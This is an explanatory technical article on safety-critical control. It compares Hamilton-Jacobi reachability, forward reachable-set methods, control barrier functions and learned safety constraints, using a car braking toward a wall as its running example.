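# Reachability analysis, control barrier functions and safe reinforcement learning compared with learned safety constraints

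## What does it mean for a controlled system to be safe?

Control theory is the study of how to steer machines and processes by adjusting inputs such as an engine's throttle or a water main's valves. Much of it concerns performance, such as holding a speed or following a path. Safety-critical control seeks to prove that a controller can keep a system out of certain states altogether. Two of its main tools are reachability analysis, which computes the states from which failure can still be avoided, and control barrier functions (CBFs), which limit each action so that the system stays among those states. Machine learning has since added two approaches. Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error while trying to limit harm during training, and other methods learn the safety constraint itself from data. Researchers in these areas often mean different things by "safe".

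### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall, with no room to steer. Its *state* is the set of numbers that describe its situation at one moment, here its distance to the wall, p, and its speed toward the wall, v. The *input* is what the controller can choose, here how hard to brake, up to 5 m/s². A *disturbance* is anything that affects the car but that the controller does not choose, such as a wet patch of road. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state, input and disturbance. A *policy*, which control engineers also call a "controller", is a rule that picks an input for each state, such as "brake fully once the wall is closer than 50 m".

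At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. The *failure set* contains the states that count as failures in themselves, which here are those in which the car has run into the wall. A car that stops exactly at the wall has not failed. If the car is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, it has not hit anything, and a sensor that measured only distance would show plenty of room, but full braking will only slow it to 10 m/s by the time it reaches the wall. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses this braking problem to show why checking for obstacles is not enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, which at that instant breaks no rule.

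The doomed states and the failure set together form the *backward reachable tube*, which one finds by working backward in time from failure. The remaining states, from which some permitted control avoids failure forever, form the *maximal safe set*. For a car approaching the wall, that set is p ≥ v²/10.

The set is safe because it has *controlled invariance*, which means that from any state in it, some permitted control keeps the system inside for all time. Under full braking, the car's distance to the wall and its remaining braking distance, v²/10, both shrink at v metres per second. The margin between them stays constant, so a car that starts with a margin of zero or more keeps it until it stops. The larger set "not touching the wall" lacks this property because it contains the car at 30 m, which will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

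Smaller sets can also be controlled-invariant. A designer who planned on braking at only 2 m/s² would get p ≥ v²/4, which requires 100 m at 20 m/s. The proof is equally valid, but the set excludes a lot of harmless driving. Any controlled-invariant set outside the failure set is a *safe set*, and larger ones are usually preferable. For the car, one line of algebra gives the largest. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes computing the largest safe set as difficult for nonlinear systems with limited inputs. According to the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), reachability analysis yields approximately the maximal safe set, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier function takes less computation to obtain and generally covers only part of that set.

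A *safety filter* applies the safe set at run time. It sits between the policy and the brakes, checks each proposed action, and replaces or corrects any that would take the system out of the safe set. Suppose the filter acts ten times a second. At 60 m and 20 m/s, it lets the driver hold speed, because the car will be at 58 m by the next check. At 41 m and the same speed, holding speed would put the car at 39 m, too close to stop in time, so the filter brakes. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call a filter perfect when it steps in only if the proposed action would take the system out of the maximal safe set. A filter can measure how close a state is to the edge of that set with a *safety value function*, which gives the smallest margin that the best control can preserve. A value of zero or more means the state is safe.

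Aircraft already use filters of this kind. Hobbs and colleagues recount how, in May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That manoeuvre is an example of a *backup policy*, a fixed controller that brings the system to a region already known to be safe. The filter works the same way whatever the reason for the dive and whether a person or a neural network is flying, and verifying it does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter is meant to raise confidence, and that the designer still needs some confidence in the main controller.

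### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns the policy, so no one has to derive it. The designer supplies a *reward*, a number that scores each step, and the program adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. To find out which actions earn reward, the program has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. This is called *exploration*, and it can be unsafe. A learner rewarded for stopping quickly and close to the wall will find out where the wall is by hitting it, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road. Even after training, a policy may meet states it never tried. According to *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), control theory starts from a model and can offer guarantees under known conditions, while reinforcement learning starts from data and adapts well to new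 settings but gives up those guarantees. The paper's overview of methods lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which never builds a model of the dynamics, as "none intrinsic", so any guarantee has to come from something added, such as a filter.

### Every time, nearly every time, or on average

Brunke and colleagues sort the assurances that such additions can provide into three levels, and the car can illustrate each one.

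A **worst-case** guarantee covers every trajectory that disturbances within assumed bounds can produce. If the road may be wet, so that the brakes deliver anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², the controller must always plan for 4 m/s². The stopping distance it allows for at 20 m/s then rises from 40 m to 50 m, and the extra 10 m is unnecessary on a dry road. The guarantee does not apply on ice that allows only 3 m/s², because that is outside the assumed bounds.

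**High probability.** Suppose instead that measurements show the brakes delivering at least 4.5 m/s² on 99 approaches out of 100. A controller that starts to brake at 45 m then stops in time with a probability of at least 99%. This is less wasteful, but the strength of the guarantee depends on what the probability refers to. Brunke and colleagues write the condition for each moment separately. If the moments were independent, a system that is safe with probability 99.9% at each of a thousand moments would stay safe through all of them only 37% of the time. A guarantee for the whole trajectory is much stronger, but it still needs a time limit. According to *EigenSafe* (2025), a paper on estimating the probability of safety, the chance of staying safe forever is typically zero from every state unless some control can make the system safe almost surely.

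**Average cost.** The weakest guarantee assigns a cost to violations and keeps the expected total below a budget. Reinforcement learning mostly uses this form, called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Let the cost be the speed of impact in m/s, with a budget of 0.1 per approach. A policy meets this budget if it hits the wall at 1 m/s once in ten approaches, or at the full 20 m/s once in two hundred. Oh and colleagues object to this form because it allows rare catastrophes on single trajectories as long as the average stays low. They also point out that a CMDP with a budget of exactly zero forbids failure outright.

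Weaker forms of safety can be justified. Schoellig and colleagues note that a strict constraint may be impossible to satisfy under uncertainty, or so conservative that the machine barely does its job. A worst-case proof may well be warranted for avoiding collisions, but not for preventing a room from occasionally overshooting a comfortable temperature. Readers can easily mistake one form for another because the papers all use the word "safety".

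### What the proofs take for granted

The reasoning about the car worked only because somebody supplied a model (how fast the brakes slow the car) and a failure set (the wall). In general, Derajić writes, reachability analysis needs the system's dynamics, the limits of its actuators, a failure set and, if the result is to hold under disturbances, bounds on those disturbances. The proof then holds for the system as described. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from the model are invalid when the real machine departs significantly from it.

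A model of the system and a definition of its failure set can both be hard to obtain. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) observes that accurate models are often unavailable, and that existing models tend to be either simplified and incomplete or too complex to use. Systems built from neural networks pose a related problem. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) argues that control engineers' methods of analysis are difficult to transfer directly to learned systems because they rest on explicit equations. Some failure sets are easy to specify, such as collisions with a wall, but others are not. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any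 terrain that would flip it over. People can recognise much of this terrain, but nobody has a formula for it.

### Three meanings of "learned"

Data can fill some of these gaps. The result is a *learned safety constraint*, a constraint or certificate whose form comes from data rather than a derivation. The term covers at least three different objects, which can provide different guarantees.

One kind of learned safety constraint is a network fitted to a known failure set. The failure set and the system's dynamics are both given, and the network is trained only to approximate the result of a reachability calculation more quickly. Derajić trains networks this way because the calculation can take seconds to minutes even for a robot with few state variables, far too slow to repeat each time the robot sees a new obstacle. A correct answer exists, and in small problems the network can be checked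 against it. Errors are most dangerous near the boundary of the safe set, where even a small one can label a state safe when failure is already unavoidable. A low error on sampled states does not guarantee a low error on the states between them.

A *critic* is a network, trained alongside a policy, that predicts future cost. It needs no model of the brakes, only a signal whenever a violation happens. Training passes later violations back to the states that came before them, so a state where nothing has yet gone wrong can already have a high predicted cost, as *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. After enough crashes, the critic would predict a high cost for the car at 30 m. But the prediction also depends on the policy that will act from that state. If the driver in training always braked late, the critic would predict a high cost at 60 m as well, although a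 better driver could stop with 20 m to spare. *EigenSafe* describes learned critics as surrogates that are not calibrated to the actual chance of staying safe, so their output should not be read as a probability.

The third object is a constraint inferred from demonstrations or labels, for cases where nobody can supply the failure set. In *inverse constraint learning*, which Qadri and colleagues study, an algorithm receives an expert's safe trajectories and the reward the expert was pursuing, and looks for rewarding behaviour that the expert avoided. If every driver starts to brake before the 40 m mark, although driving on would save time, then something past that mark is presumably forbidden. A constraint can also be inferred from states or images that people have marked as safe or unsafe. An error in an inferred constraint is much harder to catch than one in a fitted network, because there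 is no separately stated failure set to check the result against.

### Why networks are harder than cars

The car has two state variables, one controller and a wall that doesn't move. An electricity grid, a road system or a water network may have thousands of coupled states and many local controllers that each see only part of the system. Samari and colleagues call it intractable to build one certificate for an entire network of that size, and say the usual remedy is to certify the parts and then combine the results. Combining them is difficult because, as Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026) point out in *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, a system made of safe parts is not in general safe. For example, a robot that backs away from an obstacle may back into another robot. The connections can also change while the system runs. In *A Scalable Decentralized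 Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let controllers leave and rejoin their communication network. N controllers then have 2^N possible connection patterns, which is 16 for the four small grids in their test and over a billion for thirty. Each controller computes its own local certificate, so the total work grows only in proportion to N. Many factors interacted to cause the blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid drops in output and generators disconnecting, according to the expert panel's final report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators.

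## How does reachability analysis find the states from which failure can be avoided?

One line of algebra gave the maximal safe set for a car approaching a wall. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers compute the set numerically. The most general method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backward from the failure set and can handle nonlinear dynamics, limited inputs and bounded disturbances together. Other methods work forward from the system's possible starting states. Working backward gives more information, but the amount of computation grows much faster with the number of state variables.

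### The margin that the best control can keep

The calculation starts from a function ℓ that measures how far a state is from the failure set. It is positive outside the set and negative inside. For the car, ℓ is the distance to the wall, p. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) scores a trajectory by its smallest ℓ, so a car that clips a post and drives on still counts as having failed. The safety value function V is the score under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance.

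With brakes that slow the car by a = 5 m/s², the best control is to brake fully at once. The car then travels v²/(2a) before it stops, and it is closest to the wall when it stops, so

V = p − v²/(2a) = p − v²/10.

At 60 m and 20 m/s, V = 60 − 40 = 20, so the car can stop with 20 m to spare. At the same speed, V is 0 at 40 m and −10 at 30 m. The model's equations of motion don't include the wall, so at V = −10 the model car would stop 10 m beyond it. V = 0 counts as safe here, but many papers count it as unsafe.

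A disturbance lowers V. If the road may be wet, the controller has to plan for braking at 4 m/s², so V becomes p − v²/8 and the margin at 60 m falls from 20 m to 10 m.

### A game between control and disturbance

For a general system nobody can find V by trying every possible trajectory. But V has to change from one instant to the next in a particular way, and that is enough to determine it. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that one partial differential equation describes the backward reachable tube exactly. An equivalent form appears in the work of Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*:

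min { ℓ(x) − V(x,t),  ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x,u,d) } = 0,  with V(x,T) = ℓ(x).

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. The dynamics f give the direction and speed at which the state x moves under input u and disturbance d. The gradient ∇V contains the slope of V along each state variable, so its product with f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The controller chooses u to maximize this rate, and the disturbance takes the worst-case value, which minimizes it. The term ∂V/∂t accounts for the time remaining. At the end of the horizon, T, no time remains for the state to change, so V equals the present distance ℓ.

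The first entry, ℓ − V, can never be negative, because the smallest margin on a trajectory cannot exceed the margin at its start. The smaller of the two entries must be zero, so at any state either the closest approach is happening now and V = ℓ, or it is still to come and V stays constant along the trajectory as long as both sides play optimally.

The car's formula passes this test. V has slope 1 along p and −v/5 along v, while p changes at the rate −v and v at the rate −u, so V changes at the rate −v + uv/5. This rate is largest under full braking, u = 5, where it is zero. The first entry is v²/10, which is never negative.

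The result also depends on how the disturbance can respond to the controller. Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance depend on the controller's input at the same instant, but not on its future inputs. Real wind doesn't react to a pilot's inputs, but *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) justifies the rule on the grounds that, among all possible disturbances, one will happen to be the worst for whatever the controller did. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this can be too pessimistic. For example, an aircraft's exact weight may be unknown, but it hardly changes in a few seconds, whereas the game allows it to jump from one moment to the next.

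V often has kinks, where no slope exists, so mathematicians use a weaker notion of solution called a viscosity solution. Hirsch and colleagues proved that exactly one continuous viscosity solution exists under fairly mild conditions, even if the obstacle moves. Roughly, the permitted inputs and disturbances must be bounded and the dynamics must vary continuously. A numerical method therefore has a single correct solution to approximate.

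### Solving backward in time

A solver stores a value of V at each point on a grid of possible states. It starts at the end of the horizon, where V = ℓ, and steps backward in time. At each step, it estimates the slope of V at each point from neighbouring points, finds the best input and worst disturbance for that slope, and updates V. It then keeps the smaller of the old and new values, so a state marked as unable to avoid failure stays marked that way. Without this rule, the calculation would only check where the system is at the end of the horizon, and a car that passed through a post would count as safe if it ended up clear of it.

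The tube grows as the horizon lengthens. With a horizon of one second, a car at 20 m/s is in the tube if it is within 17.5 m of the wall, because it travels that far in one second even while braking. The distance is 30 m for two seconds, 37.5 m for three and 40 m for four. Longer horizons add nothing, because the car has stopped by then. V has converged, and the car can always avoid the wall from any state outside the tube.

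Mitchell and colleagues tested their solver on two aircraft flying level at fixed speeds, one trying to get close to the other. Their two-dimensional positions and headings make six variables, but only the relative position and heading matter, which leaves three. When the aircraft are identical, the problem has an exact solution, and the researchers compared the grid's answer with about 240,000 points on the exact solution's surface. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was under 3% of a cell. They also ran about 1,600 cases with recorded traffic data from the control centre for northern California and Nevada. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

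However, the error can go in either direction. The solver computes V as accurately as it can, but its errors are not guaranteed to be on the safe side. A computed boundary therefore needs its own safety margin, which, judging by this test, should be at least about one cell.

### A filter that acts only at the boundary

With V stored in a table, a safety filter takes little extra work. The simplest version in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) leaves the policy's action unchanged while V is positive. At the boundary, it switches to the input that maximises the rate in the equation above, which for the car is full braking. If V is exact, this is a perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' sense.

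The filter also produces jerky control. Derajić points out that in many systems the dynamics are linear in the input, so the best input lies at a corner of the permitted range, such as full brakes or none, hard left or hard right. If a policy keeps pushing toward the boundary, the filter switches back and forth between its own extreme action and the policy's. Borquez and colleagues consider this jitter undesirable on real machines. They compute the whole set of inputs that preserve safety at a given state, so that a filter can choose one close to what the policy proposed. This can help a drone near an obstacle, which can often climb, turn or slow down, and may not need full power for any of them. It doesn't help the car, because at its boundary only full braking stops V from falling. Borquez and colleagues also describe a filter that starts to blend in the safe action before the system reaches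 the boundary, much as a control barrier function does.

### The cost of each extra dimension

A grid with 100 points per axis has 10⁴ points for the car's two variables, 10⁶ for a system with three, and 10¹² for a system with six. At four bytes per point, the three-dimensional grid takes 4 MB and the six-dimensional one takes 4 TB. A computer with a hundred times the speed and memory could handle only one more variable.

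In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could use the grid method interactively on systems with up to three dimensions, and found four or five slow but feasible. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the method's practical limit at six. A drone's state has twelve dimensions, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation.

Some systems can be split into smaller ones. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state consists of its x and y coordinates and its heading. The change in each coordinate depends on the heading but not on the other coordinate, so the pairs (x, heading) and (y, heading) are each a complete system.

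If a square obstacle is in the car's way, the car is inside the square only when x and y are both in range at the same time. The car can escape if some steering keeps x out of range or some steering keeps y out of range, and a solver can check each condition in two dimensions. The doomed states are those where neither condition holds. With 251 points per axis, the full calculation took about 80 minutes and the decomposed one about 30 seconds, and the results were indistinguishable.

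That comparison was for a single moment. Over a period of time, x might be in range at one moment and y at another, which is not a collision. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two answers at each moment before merging the results into a tube. This is exact if some states are doomed at each moment. They used decomposition to compute tubes for drone models with six and ten variables.

This method fails when the car has to avoid two separate ranges at once, because one way of steering may avoid the first and another the second, while none avoids both. Conversely, in an example from Hirsch and colleagues, the controller can guarantee neither of two goals separately, yet it always achieves one or the other, because any disturbance that blocks the first brings about the second. Disturbances also make decomposition less exact. The analysis assumes the worst gust for each small system separately,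 although the same gust acts on both, so the combined tube can be somewhat too large, which is an error on the cautious side.

Faster solvers also let a robot update its tube as conditions change. Engineers have usually computed a tube once, over minutes or hours, and given it to the robot as a fixed table, which is out of date if the wind or the road then changes. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, made the calculation fast enough to repeat at every control step. On one workstation graphics card, their method solves the three-dimensional pursuit problem with 51 points per axis in 8.9 ms, or 112 times a second, and a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 points per axis in 16 ms, or 61 times a second. On a small computer built for robots, the rates are 35 and 19 times a second.

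These speeds depend on coarse grids. Thirty-one points along a 60 m axis are 2 m apart, and with 51 points per axis the four-dimensional problem takes 222 ms. Weekly and Bayen write that they "only move the constants" and that the exponential growth with dimension remains. Their solver needs about 0.1 s for three dimensions with 101 points per axis. At the same speed per point, six dimensions would take more than a day and about 4 TB of memory, but the card has only 20 GB.

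Weekly and Bayen's checks also show that numerical settings can noticeably change the size of the tube. In four dimensions, their tube was at first 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than the one from a standard reference program that solves the same equation. Neither program had a bug, but they used different amounts of numerical smoothing and treated the outer edge of the grid differently. After Weekly and Bayen matched both settings, the gap fell below 1%. Such gaps matter because a tube that is too small leaves out some states from which failure is unavoidable, so those states are wrongly treated as safe. Weekly and Bayen leave testing the solver as a safety filter to future work. Their closed-loop demonstration used it to decide which of six simulated drones should fly to each wildfire.

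### Pushing sets forward

The forward methods don't need a grid, but they usually don't search for the best control. The engineer fixes a controller and a set of starting states, and a program computes every state the system could reach from them. If none of the reachable states is in the failure set, the controller is safe from all of those starting states. Simulation can't establish this, because it checks one trajectory at a time. Bansal and colleagues list several tools for computing reachable states, including SpaceEx, Flow* and CORA.

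Suppose the car starts between 58 and 62 m from the wall, at 19 to 21 m/s, and brakes as hard as the road allows, at 4 to 5 m/s². The worst combination is the nearest start, the highest speed and the weakest braking. In that case the car needs 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop and ends 2.9 m short of the wall, so every car in the set stops in time.

For most systems the exact set of reachable states has no simple description, so the program encloses it in a shape that a computer can store. The simplest is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Other options are polytopes, which have flat sides, and zonotopes, which are polytopes made by adding line segments together. The enclosing shape contains every state the system can reach, but it may also contain states the system can't reach. This makes the proof sound, because if the shape misses the failure set, the system must miss it too.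 If the shape touches the failure set, the system may or may not be able to reach a failure state.

Such shapes take little memory. A box for 100 state variables takes 200 numbers, whereas a grid with only two points per axis would need about 10³⁰. But the shape can include states the system cannot reach, and this surplus can grow with every step. For example, when a frictionless pendulum makes small swings, its position and speed trace out a circle in suitable units, so a set of possible states turns about the centre without changing size. If the program encloses the states in an upright square and turns it by 45 degrees, the next upright square must be √2, or about 1.41, times as wide to hold the tilted one. The program then treats everything in the new square as possible and repeats the process. After eight steps, or one full swing, the true set is back where it began, but the square is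 16 times as wide. With steps half as long, the square ends up about 72 times as wide, because the program encloses the set twice as often.

A zonotope avoids this loss because rotating it only requires rotating each of its segments. Linear dynamics map one zonotope exactly onto another. But each new disturbance adds segments, and the program eventually has to merge some of them into a looser shape. Nonlinear dynamics are harder, and a common approach is to replace them with a linear approximation around the middle of the set and add a bound on the error, which grows roughly with the square of the set's width. A wide set therefore has a large error, which widens it further, until it overlaps the failure set and the calculation proves nothing. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the errors, but halving it along ten axes makes 1,024 pieces.

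In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues thought that forward methods might scale better to high dimensions, but that most of them struggled with nonlinear systems. In 2017, Bansal and colleagues described a similar trade-off for methods that represent sets as polytopes or ellipsoids, which scale well for systems that are linear apart from a constant term. Hamilton-Jacobi methods can represent a set of any shape, but they need a grid.

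### What a computed set proves

If V is exact and at least zero at the current state, then for every disturbance within the assumed bounds, some permitted control keeps the system out of the failure set until the horizon ends, or forever if V has converged. The calculation also gives that control. A forward set proves only that one controller is safe from the chosen starting states for the length of time computed.

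Both proofs depend on the model and on the bounds. Suppose the filter is designed for braking at 4 m/s² and the car meets ice that allows only 3 m/s². At 55 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the filter computes a margin of 5 m and does not intervene. Even if the driver then brakes fully, the car hits the wall at about 8 m/s. Wider bounds would have covered the ice, but they shrink the safe set. If the designer allows for brakes that fail completely, the safe set includes only states in which the car is stationary.

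The standard theory also assumes that the controller knows the state exactly. If the car is moving at 20 m/s and the sensors put it at 41 m when it is at 39 m, the filter computes V = 1 instead of the true value, −1. Paudel and Borquez address this by adding the estimate and its uncertainty to the state, and by treating surprising measurements as part of the disturbance. In their simulations, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when a standard filter relied on the estimate. However, the guarantee becomes probabilistic and applies to each moment separately rather than to the whole trajectory. The state also grows quickly, since describing the joint uncertainty of three variables takes six more numbers, so Paudel and Borquez replaced the grid with DeepReach, a neural network trained to satisfy the same equation approximately.

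## How do control barrier functions keep a system inside a safe set?

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is at or above zero on a safe set. Engineers often write h down as a formula, whereas a reachability solver has to compute the safety value function over a whole grid of states before a filter can use it. To check a proposed action, a filter needs only the value and slope of h at the current state, so the run-time check takes little compute even for systems far too large for a grid. However, someone first has to find h and prove that it is valid.

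### From Nagumo's condition to control

In 1942, Mitio Nagumo worked out when a system without inputs stays inside a set forever. Suppose the set contains all states with h ≥ 0, and h has a non-zero slope everywhere on the boundary, where h = 0. The system can never leave the set if and only if h is not decreasing anywhere on the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions* that other mathematicians rediscovered this around 1970. Researchers who verify systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches reached it again in the 2000s, with functions they called *barrier certificates*. Their certificate is at or below zero on the starting states, above zero on the failure set, and never increases along a trajectory, so no trajectory can lead from a starting state to the failure set.

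A barrier certificate checks a system whose controller is already fixed. An early version for systems with inputs required that some permitted input could stop h from decreasing, and it required this throughout the safe set. Under that rule, a car with a 20 m margin could never let the margin fall to 19 m. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed the rule so that h may decrease, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. For a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the motion without input and g is the effect of the input u, the condition is

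∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h. It is usually α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive number. If some permitted input satisfies the inequality at every state in the safe set, h is a control barrier function. With γ = 0.5 per second, a margin of h = 20 m may shrink by at most 10 m per second, and a margin of 2 m by at most 1 m per second.

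When α(h) = γh, we can prove that h stays above zero by multiplying it by e^(γt). The product changes at the rate e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and the condition ensures that this rate is never negative. The product therefore never falls below its starting value h(0), so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), and h can shrink toward zero but cannot cross it. For other choices of α, we compare h with a quantity that falls at exactly the permitted rate, and h can never drop below that quantity.

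Allowing h to decrease does not reduce the number of sets that the method can certify. A theorem in the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues covers any closed and bounded safe set where h has a non-zero slope on the boundary. If some control law keeps the system inside such a set, then h satisfies the barrier condition there for some α.

### The smallest correction

Many inputs may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed:

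minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 and u within the actuators' limits.

This is a *quadratic program*, which minimises a quadratic quantity subject to linear constraints. The barrier condition is linear in u because the state and its slopes are fixed numbers when the filter chooses u. Computers solve small quadratic programs fast enough for real-time control. If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

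For the car, take h = p − v²/(2a) with a = 5 m/s², which is the safety value function from the previous section. It changes at the rate −v + uv/5, so with α(h) = 0.5h the condition becomes

u ≥ 5 − 2.5h/v.

At 60 m and 20 m/s, h is 20 and the filter requires at least 2.5 m/s² of braking. At 40 m, h is 0 and it requires full braking. The choice of γ determines how early the filter steps in:

| Distance at 20 m/s | Margin h | Braking required, γ = 0.5 | Braking required, γ = 2 |
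| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | 3.75 m/s² | 0 |
| 45 m | 5 m | 4.4 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

The safe set is the same whether γ is small or very large. A small γ gives a smooth ride but interferes with harmless driving, while a very large γ makes the barrier filter behave almost like the reachability filter, which acts only at the boundary.

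The program can also include the task. In a cruise control example from Ames, Xu and colleagues, the car should hold a set speed and keep a safe distance from the car in front. They make the distance a hard constraint and let the program violate the speed target at a penalty. Behind a slower car, the controller therefore slows the car below the set speed to keep a safe distance.

### When the input does not affect h directly

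Although failure for the car means hitting the wall, h = p does not work as a barrier function, because p changes at the rate −v, which does not contain u. The barrier condition becomes −v + 0.5p ≥ 0, and nothing the driver does has an immediate effect on whether it holds. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, the condition holds, so the filter permits full throttle. When it fails at 39 m, the car can no longer stop in time. The same problem arises in most mechanical systems, where safety concerns position but motors and brakes change acceleration.

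A *high-order barrier function* repairs this by adding a second condition. Define h₂ = ḣ + γ₁h, which for the car is −v + γ₁p. If h₂ stays at or above zero, then h satisfies the ordinary barrier condition and cannot become negative. The rate of change of h₂ does contain the input, so the filter can enforce ḣ₂ + γ₂h₂ ≥ 0, which works out as

u ≥ (γ₁ + γ₂)v − γ₁γ₂p.

If the input first appears in the third derivative, the engineer adds another layer. When every α is linear, as here, the result is called an exponential barrier function. The engineer can then choose the γ's with standard methods from linear control. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues describes such a function for a simulated two-legged robot that must place its feet on stepping stones.

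The guarantee covers a smaller set than p ≥ 0, because the car must also start with v ≤ γ₁p. In a simulation from *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026), an object moves at 25 m/s toward a wall at 1 m, and the edge of the safe zone is at 3 m. An object that started at 5 m, inside the safe zone, still hit the wall, even though the simulation set no limit on acceleration. With the paper's γ₁ of 4.5, the guarantee at 5 m covers speeds only up to 9 m/s. Moon and colleagues replace one term of the condition with one that grows without bound as the object nears the wall. This prevented the collision but required accelerations that real machines may be unable to produce.

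The braking limit also restricts γ₁. At the edge of the guaranteed set, the car must brake at γ₁v. With γ₁ = 0.5 and a speed of 20 m/s, that is 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. Setting γ₁ = 0.25 reduces this to 5 m/s², but the car must then stay at least 80 m from the wall at 20 m/s, even though it can stop in 40 m. The formula p − v²/10 requires only the stopping distance because it includes the braking limit.

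### Finding a valid function

The theory provides no general method for constructing h. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe how engineers commonly approximate the system by a linear one, design a stabilising controller for it, and derive h from the proof of stability. The resulting function often approximates the safe set well, but the real nonlinear system may violate the barrier condition. They call such a function a *candidate* until someone has checked the condition at every state in the safe set.

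If the dynamics and h are polynomials, a computer can perform this check without sampling states. A polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative, so the check succeeds if a solver can rewrite the barrier condition in that form. The solver can also search for h, but the unknown polynomials then multiply one another, so it has to fix some while it adjusts the others. Researchers have found barrier functions for lane keeping and cruise control this way. Another option is to train a neural network as h, but the network still has to be verified.

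An invalid h can leave the quadratic program without a solution. Suppose the designer uses h = p − v²/10, but the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². At 45 m and 20 m/s, the condition requires braking at 4.4 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. Software can relax the constraint to get an answer, but then the safety proof no longer applies. With h = p − v²/8, which assumes the wet-road limit, the program always has a solution inside the safe set because braking at 4 m/s² holds h constant.

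### Disturbances

A *robust barrier function* satisfies the condition under the worst disturbance within assumed bounds. The inequality becomes

max_u min_d ∇h(x) · f(x,u,d) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where f now includes the effects of the input u and the disturbance d. It contains the same contest between control and disturbance as the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. If a downhill slope can take up to 1 m/s² off the car's braking, the designer uses h = p − v²/8, and the filter requires u ≥ 5 − 2h/v. At 60 m and 20 m/s, that is 4 m/s² instead of 2.5.

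For complicated systems, the worst disturbance may be hard to find at every state. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* that many methods instead subtract an upper bound on the harm a disturbance could do. This is easier to compute but can make the filter too cautious. Other methods use the exact worst case, which requires a detailed model of how the disturbance acts.

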